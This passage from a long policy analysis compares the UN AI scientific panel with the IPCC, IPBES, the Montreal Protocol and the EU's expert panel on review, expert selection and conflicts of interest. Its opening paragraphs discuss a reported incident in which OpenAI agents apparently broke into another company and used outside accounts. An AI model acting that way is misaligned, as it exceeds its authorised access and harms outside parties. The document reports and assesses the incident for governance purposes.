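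This dispute is partly about what "misaligned" means. OpenAI presumably did not intend its agents to break into another company, which is enough to make them misaligned in the panel's sense, however careless the company was. The panel also said in its press release that the "immediate lesson" was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The critics have a stronger case about emphasis, because the panel calls misaligned goals the graver concern and gives them most of its attention.

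Tucker and colleagues also noticed a problem that a reviewer should have caught. The panel explains early in the brief that words such as "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds. Later it writes that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues think this attributes a motive to the agents, which is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer. One round of comments from people who disagree with the panel would probably have made it remove the sentence or defend it.

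Review would not have settled the argument about remedies. The panel discusses civil liability but says that applying it to advanced AI raises difficult questions, including about causation and losses too large for one firm to cover. Tucker and colleagues think that liability for corporate misbehaviour already gives governments sufficient grounds to act, without appealing to contested catastrophic risks. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so it cannot choose between these positions, but it could have set out the second one more fully.

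Four days after the brief came out, Ahmed published the allegations about the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Whether or not these allegations are sound, conflicts of interest matter more in a document that outsiders have not reviewed, because no independent reader has had a chance to catch a slanted passage before governments read it.

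### Can later versions make up for less review?

The case for less scrutiny is that a brief can be corrected quickly. The panel can post a new version within days, whereas anyone who finds a mistake in an IPBES report has to report it to the secretariat, which then starts a formal procedure, according to the IPBES guide to assessments. The IPCC's protocol for corrections excludes knowledge that appeared after the report's cut-off date. A brief has no such limit, so the panel can add new evidence as well as fix errors.

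This flexibility matters when sources are changing. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* documents several revisions to the companies' early accounts. For example, OpenAI first reported that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and later clarified that some other incidents were separate. Dubach argues that the failure would be to change claims silently, not to revise them, because a dated correction preserves what people knew at the time and why they changed their minds.

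I find this persuasive for facts about an incident. It works less well for framing, which later versions rarely change, and it does little for people who read only the first version. The panel chose to release the brief in a week when heads of government were in New York, and a minister who read it then is unlikely to download it again in December. Many readers of the IPCC's 2007 sea-level projections missed the qualifications in much the same way.

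The label "advance unedited version" also does not make clear that outside scientists have yet to check the findings. At the UN, it normally means that the official editors have not yet corrected the language and layout, so a reader who knows the term will expect typing errors. It would be more useful for the first page to state who has reviewed the text, when the panel will next look at it, and which claims rely solely on a company's statements.

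Review also doesn't have to take eight weeks. The InterAcademy Council's idea of answering only the most serious comments would suit a short document well. The panel could send a brief to ten outside experts, including a few likely to disagree with it, give them five working days, and publish their main objections with its replies. That would have delayed the September brief by perhaps ten days, so it would have missed the High-Level Week unless the panel had started writing before METR reported.

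| | Thematic brief, September 2026 | Pandemics workshop report | 1.5°C special report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to publication | 67 days from the first disclosure | About 3 months from the workshop | 34 months from the request |
| Outside review | None announced | Scientific peer review | Two rounds of expert review, then government comments |
| Who stands behind it | 40 members of the panel | 22 experts | The authors, with a summary approved by governments |
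| What happens to new evidence | New versions at the same address | Later assessments may use it | Later reports cover it |

The pandemics report is an awkward comparison for the panel because it took a similar amount of time and still included a peer review.

### Who should be able to start a rapid report, and when

The plenaries of the IPCC and IPBES decide which assessments to undertake, though outside bodies can request them. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the UN's biodiversity treaty, made such a request in December 2022. According to the Convention, IPBES responded by approving two fast-track assessments at its next session. Outside experts first saw a draft of one of them, on monitoring, in November 2025, almost three years after the request. This process would be too slow for responding to an AI incident.

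The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may write a brief on any issue of concern "as it deems necessary". It doesn't need any government's agreement, and no government can stop it. UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the briefs as a way to address developments as they arise, which suggests that events usually trigger them. But the panel has published no criteria for choosing one event over another. Tucker and colleagues ask why the panel chose the incident it covered first, and without criteria it cannot give much of an answer.

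Before the IPBES plenary, governments and others send in requests, and the expert panel and bureau rank them in a report that analyses how relevant each is to science and policy. The UN AI Panel could copy this procedure but leave out the plenary. Any government, AI security institute or outside evaluator could request a brief. The panel would decide within, say, two weeks and publish its reasons, including when it refuses. A quarter of the members could also force a brief onto the agenda, to stop the co-chairs from controlling it. Companies should be able to submit evidence but not to start or delay a report.

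A legal test would be a poor trigger for a rapid assessment. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, because the act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. A panel that waited for an official incident report might never have begun its assessment. A test based on damage could also miss incidents like this one, which the panel took up mainly for what it suggests about more capable agents.

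Capability indicators would trigger too many reports. If the panel wrote a brief every time METR's time horizon doubled, it would write about four a year at the rate since 2024, in addition to briefs on anything else. Regular growth of this kind belongs in the key updates or in a table refreshed every month.

A rapid report is worth writing if someone relying on the latest annual report would now be wrong, or much too confident or doubtful, about something they must decide before the next annual report. People outside the company concerned should also have examined the evidence, because otherwise the panel would mostly be repeating a press release under the UN's name.

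The OpenAI incident narrowly passes. It hardly changed the panel's conclusion, since the panel had already warned in July that safeguards were falling behind, but it strengthened the evidence because the behaviour had now occurred in what Bengio called "a real system, not a laboratory". The incident did not meet the condition about outside evidence until METR reported at the end of August. In July, the panel could responsibly have published no more than a one-page notice that it was looking into the incident, with a date for the brief.

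## Who should choose the experts?

The people who nominate experts seem to influence the makeup of an author team at least as much as the people who make the final choice. The experts IPBES selects have almost the same mix of regions and genders as its nominees, and some scientists in poorer countries are never considered by the IPCC because their governments nominate nobody. The UN AI Panel avoided part of this problem by letting anyone apply. But its 40 members serve for three years, and some of the subjects they will have to assess by 2029 probably do not exist yet.

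### Selection at the IPCC

The IPCC recruits authors once governments have agreed the outline of a report. Hughes's *The Order of Scientific Assessment* (2024) describes the steps:

1. The secretariat asks governments and observer organisations for names, and gives them about three months.
2. In each country, an official contact called the focal point, often in the environment ministry or the weather service, collects applications and sends the government's list to the IPCC.
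3. The technical support units compare the candidates' publication records. One common measure is the h-index, where a score of 20 means that a person has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.
4. The bureau of each working group selects the authors and reports to the plenary on how it did so.

Under the IPCC rules, an author team should reflect the range of scientific views, mix newcomers with experienced authors, and aim for balance between regions and genders. It should include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. The bureau may also choose people nobody nominated if it knows them through their work. Hughes and colleagues write that governments approve the final author lists, but the rules only let governments give guidance and review the selection. A government therefore has most influence when its focal point decides whom to nominate.

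A government can also stop cooperating. In February 2025, President Trump pulled the US out of an IPCC meeting in China and ordered scientists at two federal bodies to stop work on the seventh assessment, according to a report cited in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025). This disrupted the usual federal nominations. The US still has 55 authors, presumably because observer organisations can nominate people too, but that is down from 74 in the sixth assessment. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, went from eight authors to one, who has since retired.

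### Selection at IPBES

IPBES applicants fill in an online form, attach a CV and declare possible conflicts of interest. A government or an organisation must then confirm the nomination. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel selects the experts, which can mean reading hundreds of applications (IPBES, 2025). The plenary elected the current panel in February 2026 for three years (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026*, 2026). Panel members who want to write for an assessment must give up their seats.

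IPBES allows at most 20% of its selected experts to come from nominations by organisations (the IPCC has no such limit), so it relies heavily on governments' nominations. The US, for example, supplied the third-largest number of nominations up to 2022 but has announced that it intends to withdraw. If it does, American scientists may have to compete for the places open to organisations' nominees.

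IPBES also has a formal procedure for filling gaps in its teams of experts. If a team lacks people from some region, gender or field, the assessment's co-chairs and chapter leaders look for candidates, who are nominated after the expert panel approves them. By June 2022, IPBES had added 334 experts in this way, about 18% of the total. This procedure is the part of the IPBES rules that an AI panel could use most, because it lets leaders recruit people to fill gaps they discover during the writing.

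### Who gets in

| | IPCC, sixth assessment | IPCC, seventh assessment | IPBES, all calls to June 2022 | UN AI Panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations or applications | 2,858 | 3,771 | 6,070 | Over 2,600 |
| Experts selected | 721 initially | 664 | 1,480, before gap-filling | 40 |
| Share selected | 25% | 18% | 24% | 1.5% |
| Women | 33% | 46% | 39% | 48% |
| Regional balance | 44% from developing countries and economies in transition | 51% from developing countries and economies in transition | 53% from Africa, Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean | All five UN regions; at most two people per nationality |

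The figures for the seventh assessment come from IPCC (2025). The latest large IPBES team is for the second global assessment, due in 2028. It has three co-chairs, from Kenya, the United States and China, and more than 120 experts, according to the University of Nairobi's *IPBES Announces Co-Chairs for Second Global Assessment of Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services*. A review by IPBES (2022) has the fullest data on nominations, but it combines assessments with task forces and counts some people more than once.

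| | Share of IPBES nominations | Share of experts selected |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 17% | 15% |
| Asia-Pacific | 20% | 20% |
| Eastern Europe | 7% | 9% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 17% | 18% |
| Western Europe and others, including North America | 39% | 38% |
| Women | 37% | 39% |

The expert panel had about four nominees for every place, so it could have changed the balance between groups more, but its selections mostly kept the balance of the governments' nominations. No group's share changed by more than two percentage points. France supplied 239 nominations, Bangladesh four and Viet Nam one. Another 1,447 people applied but dropped out because no government or organisation confirmed them.

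The IPCC's figure of 51% also depends on whether one counts authors by citizenship or by where they work. Half of the new authors are citizens of countries in the global south, but Tandon found that only 42% work there. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Both measures are useful, because a Kenyan scientist in London may know Kenya well but has access to a British university's library, colleagues and research money, which a scientist in Nairobi may lack.

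The gender and regional mix of IPCC authors has changed a great deal. In 1990, fewer than 10% were women and fewer than 20% came from institutions in the global south, according to Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*.

### Who is left out

Some scientists never get a nomination. When the IPCC surveyed its members about the fourth assessment, half of the focal points from developing countries and economies in transition said they had nominated nobody, while more than 90% of those from developed countries had nominated someone. Only 38 governments replied, and Hughes suspects that the true share nominating nobody was higher, because governments that answer such surveys probably take more interest in the IPCC. Scientists from developing countries have also complained that their focal points do not know who the relevant experts are, or put politics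 before qualifications. Some of these scientists apply through an international organisation or another country instead.

The publication measures then favour people at well-known universities who write in English. In a 2003 study that Hughes cites, English-speaking countries published 66% of the journals in a major science index and 85% of those in its social science counterpart. Social scientists who publish in other languages are therefore at a particular disadvantage.

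The overall shortage of social scientists is harder to measure. The IPBES review could not analyse the balance of disciplines because the secretariat had not systematically recorded experts' disciplines. IPBES planned to start doing so, ten years after its founding.

Early-career researchers have had less time to collect citations. For the fifth assessment, the IPCC's Working Group II tried to correct for this by asking respected scientists about younger candidates whom its bureau did not know. That may have helped, but it also favours young researchers with well-connected supervisors. The IPCC's rule about newcomers only partly solves the problem, because a newcomer can be a 60-year-old professor.

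A place on the team does not guarantee much influence either. Hughes and colleagues report that some authors from developing countries drop out as the work grows, often because they lack the research assistants that colleagues in richer countries have. Their names stay on the chapter, so the published list overstates their contribution. When the sixth assessment's meetings moved online, poor internet connections cut some authors off altogether.

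### Which remedies have worked

Targets for team composition have the best record. The share of women rose from 8% in the IPCC's first assessment to about a third in the sixth and 46% in the seventh. Hughes credits growing awareness and formal selection criteria. More women were also entering climate science during those decades, so the criteria do not explain the whole rise. But the increase of 13 percentage points between the sixth and seventh assessments was probably too fast to be explained by that trend alone.

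Authors need travel support because they work unpaid, and it has helped raise the number of authors from developing countries. But it does little to help them in the months between meetings. One researcher told Hughes and colleagues that inclusive access does not automatically make participation inclusive, and the IPCC's experience with journals supports this. Working Group I first arranged free journal access for its authors during the fourth assessment. In the fifth, Working Group III could not, and some authors had to ask colleagues for papers. A shared library for the sixth assessment was still awkward to use.

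The fifth assessment also introduced chapter scientists in two of the working groups. They are usually early-career researchers who help authors with technical and logistical work, according to InterAcademy Partnership's *IPCC Key points for understanding its role and functioning* (2025). They learn how an assessment works and meet scientists from other countries, but they do not decide what the chapter says. IPBES fellows have a stronger position because they contribute to a chapter themselves. They must be 35 or younger and receive mentoring, according to IPBES's *Reminder*.

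Both schemes give young researchers experience, but neither has before-and-after figures like those for women authors. Such figures would be easy to collect, for instance by counting how many fellows later become lead authors. Fellowships would also bring an AI panel hands-on knowledge of new models, since many of the people who have it are young. The fellows should therefore draft and argue about the text, as at IPBES, instead of only managing references.

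### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The UN held a public call for candidates from 25 September to 31 October 2025, and people from more than 140 countries applied. Several UN bodies reviewed the applications, and the Secretary-General proposed a single list of 40 people, chosen for expertise, range of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. The General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026, by 117 votes to two.

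According to Desmarais, in *UN creates first global AI safety panel*, the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US representative objected that governing AI was outside the UN's remit, and that the UN should keep to work such as peace and humanitarian aid. Two American academics serve on the panel nevertheless. If governments had nominated the members, a government that opposed the panel could have nominated no one.

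Negotiators had disagreed over how much governments should control nominations. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a channel to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The outcome was closer to the richer countries' position. Anyone could apply, and the UN gave "due consideration" to governments' nominations.

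The developing countries had a reasonable case. A government that has helped choose the experts is more likely to trust them, and an open call favours people who already follow UN announcements and write good applications in English. But judging by the IPCC's record, scientists in developing countries have the most to lose when they must apply through a government office. The UN's call drew applicants from at least 35 more countries than the nominations for the IPCC's sixth assessment. The comparison is rough because an application is easier to make than a nomination, but it suggests that an open call reaches people whom focal points miss. Governments could still nominate candidates, as long as nobody needs their permission to apply.

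The UN AI Panel's limit of two members per nationality stops large countries from dominating. Five countries can hold at most 25% of its 40 seats, while the five countries with the most authors in the IPCC's seventh assessment account for 31% of the total. However, the limit does not cover where members work. Four members have their main job at large US technology companies. Both American members are academics, so these four must be citizens of other countries. A second limit, on how many members can work in any one country, would close this gap.

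The final selection was also less open than the call. The IPCC's bureau must report to governments on how it applied its criteria. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the UN's criteria in its FAQ but does not explain how the reviewers weighed them, which matters when 98% of applicants are rejected. ECNL and Global Partners Digital's *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue*, a submission from two civil-society groups, had proposed an independent nomination committee with members from each stakeholder group. It also asked for funding for people who could not afford to volunteer.

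The AI Safety Report has the simplest procedure, because Bengio, as chair, appoints the writers. This saves months and makes it easy to bring in a specialist, but it also makes the team depend heavily on whom the chair and the secretariat know and trust. That seems acceptable for a report led by one person, but a UN body that speaks to every government needs a selection process that people who distrust its leaders can accept.

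### Can 40 people cover subjects nobody foresaw?

The IPCC once chose its authors before it had finished the outline. According to Hughes, it changed the order after the third assessment, when the people in charge found they lacked experts for some sections. The UN AI Panel uses the older order. The UN chose the members, who then decided what to write about.

The panel's first brief covered an OpenAI incident that began in May 2026, more than six months after applications to the panel had closed. Some members had relevant experience in AI safety and infrastructure. But the panel's 40 members cover seven domains, an average of fewer than six per domain, so a new development may fall to only one or two of them.

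Choosing new experts for each subject would take too long. The UN took about four and a half months from opening the call to appointing the members of its AI panel, and Working Group I of the IPCC took about as long to choose its authors for the sixth assessment. The AI panel published its first brief within about half that time.

A fixed group also has advantages. Judging evidence is a skill in itself, and members who have worked together for a year know one another's strengths and blind spots. The panel could therefore keep a stable core and bring in specialists as needed, just as IPCC lead authors enlist contributing authors. Its rules already allow it to form working groups and consult outside experts informally.

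Taking advice from outside experts informally is a weakness, because readers cannot judge advice if they do not know who gave it. The panel should name these experts and say which passages they worked on. It should also ask them to declare their interests, because the person who knows most about a new AI model may well work for the company that built it. IPBES does not normally require such declarations from contributing authors.

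IPBES encourages nominees it did not select to review its drafts. The UN could similarly invite the panel's more than 2,500 unsuccessful applicants to join a public register that lists their subjects and interests, and let new people sign up at any time. When an unexpected subject came up, the co-chairs could form a working group from the register within a week or two. The full panel would still decide on the text, so adding these experts would not need a vote in the General Assembly.

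This seems better than enlarging the panel. ECNL and Global Partners Digital suggested 50 to 100 members, with thematic working groups to keep the discussion manageable. A panel of that size could cover more of today's subjects and include more people from communities that AI affects, but its membership would still be fixed once appointed.

All 40 members' terms end on the same day in February 2029, so the panel could lose most of its experience at once. If the UN replaced a third of the members each year, members would have served an average of two years just before each change, compared with three years just before a complete replacement, but the panel would get new expertise every year and still have people who knew how to produce a report.

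The drawback is that the General Assembly would have to vote on names every year, and governments could bargain over them each time. An independent committee could reduce that risk by proposing one list for all the vacant seats and publishing its reasons. Cutting everyone's term to one year would be worse, because members would face reappointment just as they were learning the job and might hesitate to write something an influential government disliked.

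## How can industry experts take part without deciding the findings?

Companies employ many of the people who know most about new AI models, but an assessment's findings can cost those companies money. The IPCC and IPBES let company experts write chapters after checking them for conflicts of interest. The EU keeps employees of AI providers off its scientific panel, and the AI Safety Report uses companies mainly as reviewers. The UN AI Panel includes company employees as full members and appears to have published no rule for handling their conflicts.

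### How the IPCC and IPBES tell a conflict from a bias

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its first 23 years. Governments adopted one in November 2011, after the InterAcademy Council's review, and have since amended it three times.

Under the IPCC (2024) policy, a conflict of interest is a current interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A bias is a strongly held point of view. The main difference is whether the person could gain directly and materially from the report's findings. A scientist who has argued for decades that the world needs nuclear power has a bias, while one who owns shares in a reactor company has a conflict.

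Bias and conflicts of interest call for different remedies. The IPCC handles bias by putting people with different views on the same team, but a person with a conflict of interest has to resolve it or leave. An AI panel could use the same distinction. It needs both researchers who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and researchers who think this fear is exaggerated, but has no need to balance one company's shareholders with another's.

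On the IPCC's form, experts disclose their jobs, consulting, research money, investments, patents, paid testimony and seats on boards. They also state who pays for their travel, and whether the work will give them confidential information or a competitive advantage. Only current interests count, which includes a pending job application but not the possibility of applying later. Leaving out possible future jobs is a large gap for AI, where researchers often move between universities and companies.

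The IPBES *Conflict of interest policy and implementation procedures* uses almost the same definitions, but differs on who judges conflicts and what happens to an author who has one.

| | IPCC | IPBES |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges authors | The bureau of their working group, which can refer cases to a central committee | One committee for everyone |
| Who sits on the committee | The elected members of the executive committee and two legal experts from UN bodies | Three bureau members, five people from the UN's regions and one legal expert |
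| How people can resolve a conflict | Give up the interest, or stay out of the discussions it affects | The same |
| If they cannot resolve it | They may not take part, with a rare exception for authors | They may not take part |
| What the public sees | Nothing, unless the committee grants an exception | Nothing, unless the person and the bureau agree |

The IPCC allows an exception for an author who can make a "unique contribution" and whose conflict of interest the committee thinks it can manage. The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception, so readers learn of a conflict only when the author could not resolve it.

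Neither policy covers contributing authors or outside reviewers, so a company engineer can write a few paragraphs of a chapter without declaring anything. The lead authors remain responsible for the text.

Little information about these checks is public. In March 2013 the IPCC's committee reviewed the forms of all 45 members of its two bureaux and found no conflicts of interest, though it asked one member for more detail, according to IPCC (2018). Some committee members had already worried that the forms contained too little information, so the IPCC's chair was to ask 13 senior figures, who also sat on the committee, to fill in more detailed ones. The result may mean that the bureau members had no conflicts, or that the forms were too vague to show any.

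A professor with a patent on a clean-energy process may profit from a favourable paragraph in an assessment as much as a company employee. Thorstensen's *Patent-holders on expert committees* compared the writing teams of several IPCC reports and found the most patent-holders on the teams covering infrastructure, industry and transport.

### The pesticide company scientists on the pollinator assessment

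IPBES faced its best-known dispute over industry authors before it had a policy. Its pollinator assessment had scientists employed by Bayer and Syngenta among its lead authors. Both companies sold neonicotinoids, insecticides that many researchers suspected of harming bees.

In December 2014, three researchers argued in a letter to the journal *Nature* that people whose funders had a financial stake in the outcome should not hold leading roles in writing such a report. IPBES replied that it had selected the company scientists for their own scientific expertise. They were also a small minority among the assessment's 77 experts, and other authors and outside reviewers would read whatever they wrote.

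The plenary adopted the conflict-of-interest policy a month after the letter, at the session described in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *3rd Session of the IPBES Plenary* (2015). IPBES had drafted the policy's main definitions in December 2012, so the letter did not create the policy. But while that draft was awaiting approval, IPBES had chosen authors for a report that covered pesticides.

IPBES kept the company scientists. The summary that governments approved in February 2016 still reported evidence that neonicotinoids kill or harm bees, though it described the evidence on honeybee colonies in the field as conflicting. Bayer and Syngenta are unlikely to have wanted the first finding. This suggests that a few company employees could not control a large team, though a critic might still suspect that they influenced the more cautious passages.

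The policy would not have removed that suspicion. The scientists would have had to declare their employment, and the committee might have let them stay if they kept out of discussions about pesticides. But the forms are confidential, so the people who wrote the letter could not have checked whether IPBES had imposed such a condition. IPBES could have answered them better by publishing who wrote and who reviewed the pesticide sections.

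### The engineers who advise on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, relies far more on industry. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports to governments every year on which uses of these substances companies can replace, and how soon. Specialist committees on subjects such as refrigeration, foams and fire protection do most of the panel's work. Many of their members are engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals or their substitutes.

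Panel members serve in a personal capacity. They must disclose any business or financial interests in the harmful substances, their alternatives or products containing either, and any company funding for their participation. The treaty's secretariat publishes these disclosures online. Governments decide what to do about the panel's text after it is written, but they do not negotiate it.

The arrangement worked well for solvents. Electronics manufacturers used a chlorofluorocarbon to clean circuit boards, and in the late 1980s many people in the industry thought it would be very hard to replace. Engineers from companies that bought the solvent tested other ways of cleaning, and some found they could change the soldering process and skip the cleaning. Government officials could not easily have discovered this from published papers. The engineers could also tell when a chemical producer exaggerated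 the difficulty of switching, and their employers had no reason to protect the producer's sales.

Industry participation worked less well for methyl bromide, a gas farmers used to kill soil pests before planting crops such as strawberries. The committee that assessed it included people close to the producers, fumigation companies and growers. In its first full assessment, in 1994, the committee found alternatives for most uses but could not agree on how far and how fast farmers could cut back. Members with ties to the industry tended to be more pessimistic. Governments that wanted to delay cuts could point to the committee's disagreement.

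In 1997 governments agreed that developed countries would end most uses of the gas by 2005, but exemptions let some farms keep using it for years afterward. It is hard to say how much of the delay the committee caused, because growers also lobbied their governments directly.

All these members had interests, so the difference was probably whether those interests opposed one another. Many buyers of solvents stood to gain from a cheaper process, while producers and growers both wanted to keep methyl bromide. Rival AI developers compete for customers but may share an interest in findings that discourage regulation. If they do, giving a second developer a seat would add little balance. An engineer from a bank, hospital or insurer that is harmed when AI systems fail might add more.

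### Company employees on the UN AI Panel

The Council on Foreign Relations reports that governments widely agreed that the UN AI Panel should be independent of large technology companies. It doubts that the panel can achieve this, because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the US.

Their work varies widely, according to the UN's *Panel Members* page. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya that applies AI to social problems, and Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare work at Google DeepMind. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta, works on the alignment and governance of frontier AI, so his work is much closer than the others' to the panel's most contested findings.

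Counting only these four understates the range of interests. Román Orús, for example, co-founded Multiverse Computing, and several academic members have helped found AI businesses. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business but now directs a research laboratory. Under the IPCC's rules, a founder's old job would not count as an interest, but any shares the founder still held would. None of this is evidence that a member has slanted a finding.

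UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that, on the day of the appointments, Ukraine raised a conflict of interest over the expert nominated by Russia, citing links to a state-owned bank and other Russian institutions. The UN lists the expert, Andrei Neznamov, as a managing director at Sberbank. An interest in a state-owned company is hard to separate from an interest in the government that owns it.

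The UN General Assembly resolution requires candidates for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members to keep these disclosures up to date. It also allows at most two members from the same organisation. But it does not specify who should judge the disclosures, whether the public may see them or what should happen to a member with a conflict. The panel's FAQ lists disclosure and service in a personal capacity as its safeguards, and mentions no procedure for members to withdraw from a discussion.

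Other UN processes go further. When governments decided in 2022 to set up a panel on chemicals and waste, they asked its designers to make sure it could address conflicts of interest and protect commercially sensitive information, as Geneva Environment Network's *Procedures for Addressing Conflicts of Interest* (2023) records. Under one biodiversity agreement, experts now promise on the disclosure form to withdraw from relevant discussions if a conflict emerges, according to the CBD. The UN AI Panel could add a similar promise to its own form.

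### The argument over donors and evidence

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had not shown how it secures its independence. They point out that the panel named its donors but did not give amounts or conditions, separate money from support in kind, or publish the members' declarations of interest. They say these omissions leave outsiders unable to tell whether anyone has captured the panel, but are not evidence that anyone has.

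Tucker and colleagues compare three ways of handling declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps the forms confidential but has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to follow the European Medicines Agency's approach and also create a standing committee that can make members withdraw. They think donors should pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link one donor's money to a particular report.

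They make two further arguments. The stronger is that the panel criticises companies for testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. This is serious because a panel with no company employees could still repeat the companies' account if it had no other data. The other argument is that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research interests of some prominent members. In the IPCC's terms that would be a bias, and the remedy would be a better balance of views and a published explanation of how the panel chose its topics, not declarations of shareholdings.

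The critics disclosed their own connections, as they ask the panel to do. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the website that published the article has received grants from the Omidyar Network, which is linked to one of the panel's donors. Readers can take these connections into account. As of October, Tucker and colleagues still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their main concerns.

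Ahmed's allegation in *Byline Times* about the panel's ties to funders of AI companies is still the most serious. No other news outlet appears to have confirmed it, and the panel does not appear to have replied publicly. The allegation deserves attention but does not yet support a strong conclusion.

Even if the ties are as close as Ahmed alleges, a donor's stake in an AI company does not give panel members a material gain unless they share in it or depend on the donor for their income. It would be more worrying if a donor had influenced the choice of topics, staff or wording. The UN's reported acknowledgement of "conflicts" could mean anything from a link that someone should have declared to an interest that affected a report. The panel could settle much of this by publishing the donation amounts, its agreements with donors and its members' declarations. The resolution already requires donations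 to be public, but it also invites the private sector to contribute and does not bar AI companies from doing so.

Industry influence over an assessment might show up in the kind of framing that Tucker and colleagues criticised in the September brief on the OpenAI incident, although that brief does not look like a favour to the company. Such framing is much harder to detect than a false number.

### The EU's independent panel and its separate forum

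The EU excludes AI companies' employees from the scientific panel its AI Act created to help the European Commission's AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Under the Commission's *Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025), members may not work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The four company employees on the UN AI Panel would almost certainly be ineligible for the EU panel.

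Members must declare any other interest, their own or a close relative's, that might seem to compromise them, and the AI Office can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. The European Commission publishes the declarations alongside the members' biographies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the AI Office must also actively manage and prevent conflicts of interest.

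The Commission filled all 60 places on the panel, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most members are academics, and others come from public bodies, independent research and civil society. This shows that there are enough qualified people outside the companies to form a panel, but not that they know as much about unreleased models as the developers' own staff.

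The EU has a partial answer to that problem. According to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), a member leading a task can ask for information from a model's provider if at least a third of the panel agrees. If the AI Office finds the request necessary and proportionate, the Commission sends it to the company. Only the members working on the task see the answer. This power, which the UN AI Panel lacks, lets the EU panel obtain some of the evidence that companies hold without giving their employees a vote.

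Companies take part through a separate Advisory Forum, which has 174 members from industry, academia and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the forum elected one co-chair for commercial members and one for non-commercial members. This arrangement separates people who represent an interest from those who judge the science, and readers know which body a statement comes from.

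The rule has gaps. It applies during members' two-year terms, so it does not stop them from joining an AI company immediately afterwards. A professor whose university receives a company grant may also pass the employment test, although the grant should appear in the declaration. The panel has existed only since June 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the rule has improved its advice.

The EU also has more reason than the UN to be strict. Its panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which could lead to action against a particular company. The UN AI Panel only writes reports, but governments will use them when they write laws, so the panel members' employers still have a good deal at stake.

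### Exclusion, disclosure or review

The broader an exclusion rule is, the more expertise an assessment loses. The *Scientists Coalition Transparency Policy* (2023), written for researchers who follow the talks on a plastics treaty, bars anyone who works for plastics companies or whose research they fund. A similar rule for AI would also exclude many academics, because companies fund so much of the field's research. The EU's narrower rule seems more workable.

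Companies might also share more with an assessment if its panel included no company employees, because a company may hesitate to show confidential test results to people who work for its competitors. The IPCC's definition of a conflict of interest covers this situation, since early access to a rival's plans would be an unfair advantage.

Requiring experts to disclose their interests takes little effort and keeps their expertise available, but disclosure alone leaves readers to work out how those interests affected the text. It works better when somebody can act on the information. Declarations of interest under the Montreal Protocol were useful partly because members with opposing interests could challenge one another.

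Serving only as reviewers looks like the best default for people who work for AI developers. They can point out that a test is out of date or that the writers have misunderstood a safeguard, but they cannot decide whether to change the text. The AI Safety Report already uses company reviewers this way, but it does not publish their comments, so readers cannot see whether a company asked for a factual correction or a gentler conclusion. Publishing company comments alongside the writers' replies would solve this with little downside, even if the other comments stayed private.

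Reviewers join late, though, and may not be able to supply information the writers failed to ask for. The writers could therefore also question company engineers at the start and publish a record of their answers. The engineers would give evidence but take no part in drafting the findings.

The UN AI Panel cannot easily switch to this model before 2029, because it already has company employees as members. But it could require them to stay out of drafting and decisions on matters that affect their employers. For the September brief, such a rule should have covered employees of OpenAI's competitors, since the brief could help or harm a rival. Excluding four people would have left 36 members. A member like Tadesse could still help write about AI in African health or agriculture, as long as the passage did not assess Microsoft's products.

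The panel's members can publish their own declarations of interest now, without waiting for the General Assembly. A small committee, including people from outside the panel, could then decide who should withdraw from which work. These checks need not delay a thematic brief. IPBES gives its committee five working days to check candidates for jobs in its support units, and an AI panel could set the same deadline for checking any specialist it brings in at short notice.

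## Should governments approve the text?

Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, which gives the summaries an authority few scientific reports have. Approval has not stopped governments from disowning the summaries, and it works worst on subjects that governments are negotiating elsewhere. The AI bodies don't use this process and would probably gain little from it, but they need a way for governments to object in public.

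### Inside an approval session

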